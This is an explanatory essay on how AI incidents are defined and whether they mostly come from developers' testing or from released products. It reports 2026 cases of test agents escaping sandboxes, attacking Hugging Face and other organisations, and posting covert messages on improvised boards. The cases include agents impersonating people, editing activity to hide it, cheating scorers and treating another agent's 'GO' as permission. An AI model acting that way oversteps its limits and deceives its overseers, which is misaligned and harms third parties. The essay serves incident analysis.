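# Where AI incidents come from, and what incident records can show about it

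## What an AI incident is, and three ways it can come from a developer

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence (AI) system leads to harm. Examples include a self-driving car hitting a cyclist and a court filing citing cases that a chatbot made up. Researchers, companies and governments record such events to find their causes and prevent repeats, much as aviation authorities record crashes.

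In 2026 these records began to support two opposite views of where incidents come from. Some of the most striking cases came from the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models broke out of an internal test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had found a fourth case of its own, and The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026) covers seven incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October. Someone who read only these disclosures could conclude that AI incidents come from AI developers, but the public catalogues would lead them to nearly the reverse conclusion. In the AI Incident Database, which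 editors compile from news reports and other public documents, 958 of 988 classified incidents are labeled "post-deployment", meaning they arose after end users had the system.

The two readers disagree partly about facts. But they may also mean different things by "incident" and "come from", and one may be talking about all incidents while the other is talking about most. It is hard to weigh the facts until these meanings are clear.

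### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published a definition in May 2024 after a review of more than 30 standards, frameworks and legal instruments. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of these kinds:

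- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The notes to the definition widen it considerably. "Use" includes misuse, intentional or not, so a scam counts. Harm can arise before anyone releases the system; the paper's example is a developer who infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. Harm to property includes financial and reputational damage to an organisation, so a break-in at a company can qualify even if it hurts nobody.

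In the same paper, an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms. A near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not, is therefore a hazard. Hazards can also include events in which no AI system did anything. For example, the OECD's monitor, which collects incidents and hazards from the news, has an entry about a company reorganisation, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The reason given for listing it is that less oversight plausibly raises the chance of future incidents. A total that adds hazards to incidents is thus a poor measure of harm.

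The line between incidents and hazards is also less firm in practice than in their definitions. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and each event gets the label that most of its articles received. If two of three articles read like accounts of a hazard, the event is labelled a hazard, so the label depends partly on how journalists wrote the story.

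The AI Incident Database defines an incident differently, as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). Its editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether it is true. "Implicated" means roughly that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the system. If there is a risk but no event yet, the editors file an "issue" instead.

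Near harm counts as an incident here only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not count, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. Even with this rule, near harm can be hard to identify from public sources. In one labelling scheme of the AI Incident Database, 41 incidents are labelled "harm caused", 15 are near misses and 44 are unclear.

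These rules affect whether events inside a developer's laboratory count as incidents. By default, the AI Incident Database excludes model errors that stay inside testing and security demonstrations that harm nobody. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as running code or using websites, with little step-by-step direction. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and the developer's own controls stop it, the event is probably a hazard under the OECD definition and would normally not appear as an incident in the AI Incident Database. If the agent gets out and enters another company's systems, both definitions can cover it. Such events do reach the catalogues once they become news. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), for example, is an entry in the monitor.

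A catalogue of harm can reasonably leave out contained failures, but their scarcity in the database is then no evidence that they are rare. The OECD's distinction is clearer for most purposes. It uses "incident" for harm that happened and "hazard" for harm that could have happened. Counts from the AI Incident Database, however, also include near harm and allegations.

### Developers, deployers, users and outside evaluators

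A developer, which EU law calls a "provider", is the organisation that trains a model or provides the system. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work or services, such as a bank that answers customers with a chatbot. A user is a person who uses the system, including anyone who misuses it.

Incidents can also come from outside evaluators, which are companies or public institutes that test a developer's model. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in a third-party evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff. The agents reached no private data.

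One organisation can have several of these roles. A developer that uses a model inside its own company, before or after public release, is also a deployer, and this is usually called internal deployment. The AI Incident Database uses "deployer" more loosely. Atherton and McGregor apply it to anyone who selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system, including attackers, so a hospital with a faulty diagnostic tool and a fraudster with a voice cloner are both recorded as deployers. Anyone who wants to compare deployers with users has to separate them by hand.

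### Place, operator and cause

The phrase "it came from the developer" has at least three meanings:

- Place: the incident happened in the developer's tests or internal use.
- Operator: the developer was running the system, wherever that was.
- Cause: a fault in the model or its safeguards contributed, whoever was running it.

The operator is the party running the AI system. It is more useful to define this as the party that put the system to work and controlled how it ran than as the owner of the machines. Many AI products send each request to the developer's computers, so if the owner of the machines were always the operator, almost every incident would come from the developer.

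Three invented events show how much the meanings differ. In the first, a developer tests an unreleased agent on a hacking exercise. The network block fails, and the agent reaches an unrelated company's website and copies private files. In the second, a software firm gives a coding agent access to its live systems and asks it to delete some test data, and the agent deletes the customer database. In the third, a fraudster uses a released image generator to make photos of a flat that doesn't exist, then collects deposits from would-be tenants.

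| Event | Developer's by place? | Developer's by operator? | Developer's by cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test agent copies files from an outside website | Yes | Yes | Yes: the agent went beyond its task and the isolation failed |
| Customer's coding agent deletes a database | No | No, the software firm's | Probably in part |
| Scam with a released image generator | No | No, the fraudster's | Doubtful |

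Only one of the three events comes from the developer if we classify them by where they happened or by who was operating the system. Classifying them by cause could give any number from one to three, depending on how much we expect of a model and its safeguards.

The deleted database is the hard case to classify, and similar incidents have happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. The paper treats such an incident as the end of a chain of causes. System factors are choices in training and design. Contextual factors are the conditions of the particular use, such as a vague request or more access than the task needs. Cognitive errors, which come last in the chain, are the agent's own failures to understand, decide or act correctly. The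 software firm can say that the agent ignored a clear instruction, and the developer can reply that nobody should give an agent permission to delete live data. Both may be right, so an incident can have both a developer's cause and a customer's cause. If we sorted incidents this way, the share with a developer's cause and the share with a customer's cause could add up to more than 100%.

The dispute in the scam case is over what a safeguard should have caught. Most people who ask for a picture of an empty flat have innocent reasons, and Atherton and McGregor note that a scam can be misuse even when the generation tool worked as designed. The developer's role would look larger if the generator had produced a forged identity card.

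In all three examples, whether an incident came from the developer has the same answer whether we judge by where it happened or by who was running the system, but the two can differ. Ezell and colleagues describe a change that the developer xAI made in May 2025 to the system prompt (the standing instructions) of its chatbot Grok, after which Grok raised alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI was running the service and its instructions caused the problem, but the problem happened in a public product. In the OECD's copyright example, the infringement takes place at the developer and is the developer's own act, but the model hasn't malfunctioned. The July break-in at Hugging Face came from the developer in every sense, because OpenAI was running an internal evaluation, mainly of an internal-only model, with reduced safeguards.

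Existing labels capture some of these meanings better than others. The timing label in the AI Incident Database comes closest to place, since it counts a system as deployed once end users, and not only developers, have it. But it fits badly when a developer runs a new internal test on a model that is already public. Another of the database's labels names the parties with operational control over the system, which is close to the operator sense. No label captures cause well. One distinguishes incidents caused by AI from those caused by humans, but its human category includes both developers' poor choices of training data and users' improper use.

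Outsiders can also establish the cause of an incident least often. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases usually lack an agent's activity logs and its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. Manifold Security, a company, keeps a ledger of harmful agent actions that the agents' operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger had 59 publicly reported incidents as of October 30, and only 24% of them came with a full disclosure of the root cause.

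### "All", "most" and "the most serious"

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all AI incidents. Any well-documented harm from a customer's use of a released product refutes the claim that all incidents come from developers' own operations, and the July break-in refutes the claim that all incidents come from released products. The claim that all incidents come from developers in the causal sense is harder to refute, because a critic has to find a harm to which no fault in the model or its safeguards contributed, and people will disagree about what counts as a fault.

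To say that most incidents are of one kind, we need a count of both kinds, with a similar chance of each being recorded. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains why raw totals fall short. A total depends on how readily people notice and report incidents, how much use there is in which an incident could occur (the exposure), and how often harm occurs per unit of that use. Released products could dominate a database because they are more dangerous, because far more people use them, or because their victims talk to journalists. To say that laboratory tests are riskier per run than ordinary use, we also need exposure figures.

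A majority of incident records need not account for a majority of harms, because one record can cover many harms. In a case study on chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 records in the AI Incident Database that fully matched their question for 2025. They estimated that these records represented between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms, since a few summarised large numbers of conversations.

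Calling an incident "the most serious" requires a ranking and fair confidence that no worse event is missing, but not a full census. People will differ on the ranking. Perset and Aranda put a death or serious harm to health first in their list of serious incidents, but they accept that each jurisdiction may judge seriousness in its own way, and reporting laws set their own thresholds. People also rank by different criteria. OpenAI calls the July break-in a "warning shot", which is mainly a judgement about what agents can now do without proper safeguards. In the OECD's terms, that is closer to a claim about hazard than about harm done. One can consistently hold that a fatal incident with a released chatbot did more harm than the break-in, and that the break-in is more worrying.

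### The four kinds of record

Evidence for any of these claims comes from four kinds of record:

- Public databases gather events mostly from the news, and the OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably holds only a subset of what happens.
- Developers' disclosures are whatever companies choose to publish about their own systems; in a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community yet has a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developer intended.
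- Evaluators' catalogues hold what outside testers find, sometimes with privileged access, as when Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's premises after the July break-in.
- Reports required by law go to public authorities under rules in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York, and Mengesha and colleagues note that none of these rules obliges the authorities to publish them.

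## The view that developers' own operations are the main source

In the summer of 2026, nearly every AI agent that made news by hacking a real organisation did so during a test. According to *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, an early August article in the AI publication Transformer, all the incidents reported by then had occurred in tests of cyber capabilities, meaning how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. This is probably the closest anyone has come in print to claiming that all AI problems so far come from developers. But the article covered only agents that hacked without permission, and it appeared before the autumn's disclosures. It makes more sense to test the broader claim than to attribute it to anyone.

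A more modest argument, that AI models can do serious harm long before anyone releases them, does have named supporters. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* sets it out at length. Companies in other industries test unreleased products all the time, but usually only their own staff are at risk. Transformer's example is a carmaker that lets employees drive souped-up trucks around a closed arena, where a crash can't hurt anyone outside. But an AI model under test can reach outsiders through a network. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, compares this to a new plane that crashed on a test flight and "fell on people who weren't even passengers".

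### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face was the bystander in July. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard test) in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left out the filters that stop customers from using them for dangerous hacking. From July 8 it launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues. Some ran on the model GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

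Many agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for each other in an internal service they all used to install software, and flaws in the same service gave them a route to the internet. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

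Accounts of the agents' goal have changed. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the attack on July 21, it said that the models had been looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to more than a thousand transcripts, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. Many could already produce the flag by reverse-engineering it. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face to learn how to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include this check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

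The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data as well as credentials for the company's messaging platform. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and July 13. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark. Agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and OpenAI found that they had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services. They then gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

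A small minority of the agents that found the message board declined to take part in the attack. One called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and wrote, "We won't." Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board once the attack had picked up, and more than 90% of them quickly joined it.

### OpenAI's other incidents

The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model, which had attracted attention in May for its mathematics, had found a way onto the internet and posted some benchmark results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI had told the model to keep those results private. The company withdrew the model, strengthened the safeguards and put it back into internal use. Nothing in Transformer's account suggests that this happened during a hacking test, so the generalisation about cyber testing may have been slightly too broad even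 in August.

Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) notes that the events closely resembled those that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI confirmed them only after Reuters had reported them. In Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), the company acknowledges that its agents had used wiki sites as impromptu message boards. The agents' notes to one another therefore caused trouble at more than one outside organisation.

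More cases followed in September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, lists a leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, a breach of an Australian government website, and attempts to hack other sites, including some of the US government's. OpenAI disclosed seven more incidents in October. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's complaint also cites incidents involving RubyGems, a repository of shared code, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

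One event in the complaint took place after OpenAI had tightened its security. California alleges that on September 20, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox (the isolated environment it was supposed to stay in) and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but did not automatically stop the run, which continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

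California also alleges that there were many more incidents than the public knows about. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had disclosed 27 by then, according to IBTimes UK. No court has tested these allegations, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. Still, the reply NPR quotes does not address the number. In it, OpenAI's spokesperson objects that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". If he is right, the cases at OpenAI are part of a wider pattern in how developers test their models.

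### Tests that involved outside evaluators

Several of the best-documented cases happened outside developers' own laboratories. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six runs. All six involved the test environment of Irregular, a company that builds and helps to run cyber tests for AI developers. In each run, Claude's task was to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had told Claude that the network was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access open.

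The six runs make up three incidents, and the model was different in each:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. Across four runs it extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning eventually identified the system as real in all four runs, and it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. Early in the run its reasoning described such an attack on the real internet as "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation.
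- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when its reasoning identified the target as real.

A few days later, OpenAI disclosed a similar case at Irregular, in which one of its models found credentials and used them to operate a real website. Transformer attributes the open connection in both companies' cases to a mistake by Irregular, while Anthropic describes a misunderstanding on both sides and says it is treating the fixes as its own responsibility. NPR reports that Meta has also said its systems hacked into places they should not have. When several developers use the same supplier, the same kind of mistake can appear in several companies' disclosures, so a growing list of developers with incidents is weaker evidence of independent failures than it might seem.

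The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident in which no developer was running the agents. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in late July, in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

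In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it described the margin in several cases as narrow because a person's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped the agent.

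AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account based on what the two organisations published, describes the October events at Epoch AI's website. Trajectory Labs, the outside tester behind them, was studying what agents do when their task has no solution. It asked the agents to obtain official answers to problems that do not exist in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. On October 20 about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live site for administrators' credentials and private evaluation logs. Epoch AI set up a decoy for them to attack and a channel for messaging its staff, and in three hours it recorded 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages. The researchers later moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the substitution and returned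 to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently.

The table compares the five test cases with the fullest accounts.

| Case | Whose model | Who ran the test | Whose test environment | Safeguards reduced? | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, July | OpenAI's | OpenAI | OpenAI's | Yes | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, account holders at other services |
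| Three incidents that Anthropic found in July | Anthropic's | Anthropic with Irregular | Irregular's | Yes, but the models kept their safety training | Three organisations |
| Website break-in that OpenAI disclosed in August | OpenAI's | Irregular | Irregular's | Yes | Operator of a real website |
| Cyber tests at AISI, July | Anthropic's and OpenAI's | AISI | AISI's | Yes | Open-source maintainers and GitHub users; no harm found |
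| Probing of Epoch AI's site, October | Reportedly Google's | Trajectory Labs | Trajectory Labs' | No removal reported | Epoch AI; no private data reached |

Only the Hugging Face attack began in an environment that a developer had built and was running by itself. If "developers' own operations" means systems that the developer was operating, the AISI and Epoch AI cases fall outside it, and the two cases at Irregular fall partly inside. In all five cases, somebody was testing a model, so the evidence fits a claim about testing better than a claim about developers. A supporter of the view can answer that developers commission much of this testing, switch off the safeguards or allow others to do so, and train the models. That answer is reasonable, but it is a claim about cause, and it departs from the idea that incidents come from what happens inside a few companies.

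### Why testing might produce more incidents than ordinary use

Testers who want to measure a model's maximum ability have to deliberately remove some of the safeguards that a public product usually has, such as standing instructions to the model, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring for suspicious behaviour. A filter that blocks hacking, for example, would also hide how well the model can hack. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily its model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when it used the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company's production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. Anthropic similarly believes that the safeguards on its public models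 would have blocked what Claude did in Irregular's environment.

These are the developers' own estimates, and both companies benefit if customers think the public versions are safe. The 100-fold figure comes from one benchmark and describes how far the tendency can drop, not the average drop. Even a much smaller effect would make an agent considerably more likely to attack outsiders in a cyber test than in ordinary use.

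The tasks also matter. A cyber test asks a model to break into something, so an agent that goes outside the test is already looking for weaknesses. That makes it much more dangerous at the outset than a customer's agent that strays from its task while editing a spreadsheet. Very hard tasks seem to increase the risk. The agents at OpenAI mostly discussed problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and Trajectory Labs made its task impossible by design. AISI found that mistakes in some of its prompts had led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope.

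Developers also work with models that nobody else has. One such model drove the main part of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's review of a training run that contributed to this model found that serious unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent as training went on, and so did agents' probing of systems beyond the limits of their tasks. Training then rewarded some of this behaviour. Only the developer is exposed to a model at this stage, when such behaviour has not yet been fully corrected.

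But missing safeguards are a better explanation than a model being unreleased. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part in the July attack, and they copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. In the three incidents Anthropic found, the newest model, an internal one, was the only one that stopped when it recognised a real target. Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases that were not a controlled comparison, but they do show that the least finished or most capable model does not always behave worst.

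Mills reports, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models did something that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The same sources say that Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. With that many runs, even a low rate of problems produces many episodes. For example, 2% of 500,000 runs would be 10,000 episodes.

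The figure of tens of thousands supports the view less than it appears to. It combines episodes from internal testing and real-world use, and Mills gives no breakdown. Some episodes come from tests in which the company tried to provoke bad behaviour. For instance, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, but Anthropic had designed tasks that the model could solve only by escaping. The total also includes failed attempts, and most episodes are not known to have caused harm, so most would be hazards rather than incidents under the OECD's definitions.

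Tests go wrong at very different rates. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, about one in 12. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counted successful intrusions across a large number of runs, many of them presumably well sealed, while AISI counted any out-of-scope action, successful or not, in one difficult exercise with an open connection. The choice of model made a large difference even within AISI's exercise. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. A laboratory could therefore run very many tests without an incident, or have several in a week, depending mainly on what it tests and how.

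The large number of test runs also doesn't show by itself that testing is the *main* source, because customers use released agents on a large scale too. The evidence does support the claim that, per run, an agent with its safeguards off, a hacking task and some route to the internet is much more likely to attack a third party than the same agent in a normal product.

Transformer also worries about internal use beyond testing, because developers increasingly rely on their own models to write code and monitor other models. OpenAI disclosed that the share of computing power it devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. A model doing such work could fudge experimental results or hide inconvenient ones, and researchers would struggle to notice. An employee with access to an unrestricted model, or a thief who stole it, could use it for an attack. Transformer also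 cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's restrictions. Apart from those notes, these are mostly things that could happen, so they are good reasons to watch internal use closely but add little to a count of incidents.

### Faulty test environments or faulty behaviour

The main objection is that the incidents were ordinary security failures that happened to involve AI. Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own three cases, which it considers "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its test. Anthropic reasons that Claude had instructions to break into a target and a false assurance that everything it could reach was simulated. A human contestant in a hacking competition might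 also mistake real systems for simulated ones, at least for a while.

*When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, a TechRadar article by a threat hunter at the security company Forescout, makes a similar argument. It compares the test environments to a company network where a firewall rule blocks one route but an overlooked connection leaves another open. Security teams have dealt with such gaps for decades, and no instruction to a model can make up for them. Security researchers also told Mills that simple fixes would have helped with some of what made the Hugging Face attack look so dangerous.

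OpenAI's own conduct gives this objection some support. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and found instances of prohibited internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes the same point in its title. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes further. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

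Each of these parties has a reason to prefer this account. California has a stronger case if OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, Forescout sells security products, and an operational failure reflects better on Anthropic's models than a behavioural one. Their main factual point still seems right, because better isolation or closer monitoring would probably have prevented most of the harm.

The reply to this objection is that the agents still did things nobody had authorised, and the state of the test environment does not explain why. AISI's case is the strongest evidence against the objection because nothing had broken there. The internet connection was open on purpose, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. AISI concluded that the errors in its prompts did "not fully explain" the behaviour, because in some runs the agent did the same things despite having all the instructions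 it needed to solve the task properly. An open connection also does not force an agent to create false identities to deceive a volunteer programmer. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, but until then it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

The Hugging Face attack also fits badly with the idea that the developer had left access open. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access, and they had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to get it. In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that what they were doing was out of bounds. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on because of the goal. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board. It treated the post as permission, though no human had given any.

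Some people close to the events think talk of rogue AI exaggerates what happened. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. Anthropic likewise saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This matters for how we describe the agents, but it doesn't answer the reply, because an agent can do unauthorised damage while pursuing the exact task someone gave it. That seems to be roughly what happened in all of these cases.

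A more serious difficulty is that an agent may not have recognised its targets as real. If it had good reason to think everything was simulated, its behaviour reveals little about what it would do outside a test. The evidence varies by case. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was not in a simulation, then persuaded itself again that it was. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real in all four runs, but in two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. AISI describes its own evidence on this point as mixed, though Transformer notes that one of the agents in AISI's case continued after referring to "real GitHub" in its reasoning.

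The two explanations are compatible, and how much each explains varies by case. The environment explains most of what happened in Irregular's tests, since a sealed network would have prevented every break-in and the newest model stopped by itself. It explains less of what happened at AISI. At Epoch AI's site, the testers' order never to give up probably explains much of what the agents did, although nobody told them to hack the site or impersonate its staff. In the Hugging Face case, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI names four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating for higher scores, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from one another.

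Whether training produced these patterns is harder to establish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and whose staff took part in the July investigation, wants independent researchers to examine the question. According to The Decoder, the issues to examine include whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the real causes. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. OpenAI found that prohibited behaviour increased during training, which suggests that training may have contributed, but this finding comes from the company's own monitors, which it had improved using what it learned from the investigation.

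This dispute matters more for predicting future incidents than for explaining where past ones came from. A badly sealed test environment is the fault of a developer or an evaluator, and so, arguably, is a badly trained model. In either case, the incident came from the people building or testing the system. If faulty environments were the main problem, such incidents should become rarer as laboratories improve their isolation and monitoring. But if the main problem was the models' behaviour, similar incidents should start to appear among customers as they gain access to capable agents. Transformer expects the second outcome, noting that models in ordinary use do have internet access, that some customers can already use versions with fewer restrictions, and that models with similar abilities and no safeguards may soon be free to download.

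By late November there were some early signs of this, although the evidence is thin. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that NewCore, which sells security for AI agents, found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into applications on its employees' accounts. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. The agents obtained no data. At Meta, employees wrote more than 24 internal posts about unprompted actions by Muse, the company's own agent, which in one case had read an employee's private Signal messages. Meta called the access to Signal messages "isolated incidents" and blamed several of the other actions on hallucinations, meaning things the model made up. The Muse case still counts as internal use because the people affected were Meta's staff, but the Grok Bot case does not, because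 NewCore was a customer and nobody had set the agents a hacking test.

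## The view that most incidents come from released systems and their users

NewCore's trouble with Grok Bot resembles a typical entry in the public databases more than the attack on Hugging Face does, because it involved a released product that went wrong while a customer was using it. The databases contain well over a thousand incidents that began after release, including scams, fake sexual images, robotaxi crashes, conversations with chatbots and court filings with invented citations.

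People who point to these records usually claim both that the harm came after release and that it was caused by someone using the system rather than by the company that built it. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

### How the MIT tracker labels incidents

The most widely available figures come from the AI Incident Tracker, which is part of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that catalogues risks from AI. The tracker doesn't collect incidents of its own. Arcola AI, which built its software, uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and give each incident a set of labels. Three of the labels concern causes:

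- Entity: whether the main cause was an AI system, a human or something else.
- Intent: whether the outcome was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing some goal.
- Timing: whether the problem arose before or after deployment to end users.

The AI Incident Database shows one set of these labels, for 988 incidents, on its own site.

| Label | Results |
|---|---|
| Timing | 958 post-deployment, 22 pre-deployment, 8 other |
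| Entity | 699 AI, 281 human, 8 other |
| Intent | 560 unintentional, 416 intentional, 12 other |

About 97% of these 988 incidents are post-deployment and 2% are pre-deployment, but the set is old. The database's incident numbers had passed 1,800 by early November 2026. According to Atherton, who writes the database's regular roundups, the incidents added from November 2025 onwards start at number 1,254. If incidents were labelled in numerical order, all 988 were added before November 2025, and the set leaves out every break-in of 2026.

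Newer figures are almost the same. Pre-deployment incidents are still 2% of the total in the tracker's current overview, and no more than a few percent in any year in its yearly charts. Neither has a stated cut-off date, so they may not include the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. But if 2% of 1,800 incidents were pre-deployment, adding 50 more from laboratories would raise the share only to just under 5%.

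The language model could simply be bad at labelling. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this. Two expert reviewers labelled ten incidents separately and then agreed on the right answers. On the labels for entity, intent and timing, all eight language models tested matched those answers more often than the two reviewers had matched each other. This is reassuring, but if only one incident in fifty is pre-deployment, a sample of ten probably contains none, so the test gives little evidence about whether a model would recognise one. The project plans a larger study and will relabel the whole database.

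Labelling mistakes are still unlikely to overturn the result, because the model would have to have mislabelled nearly half of all the incidents for the true majority to be pre-deployment.

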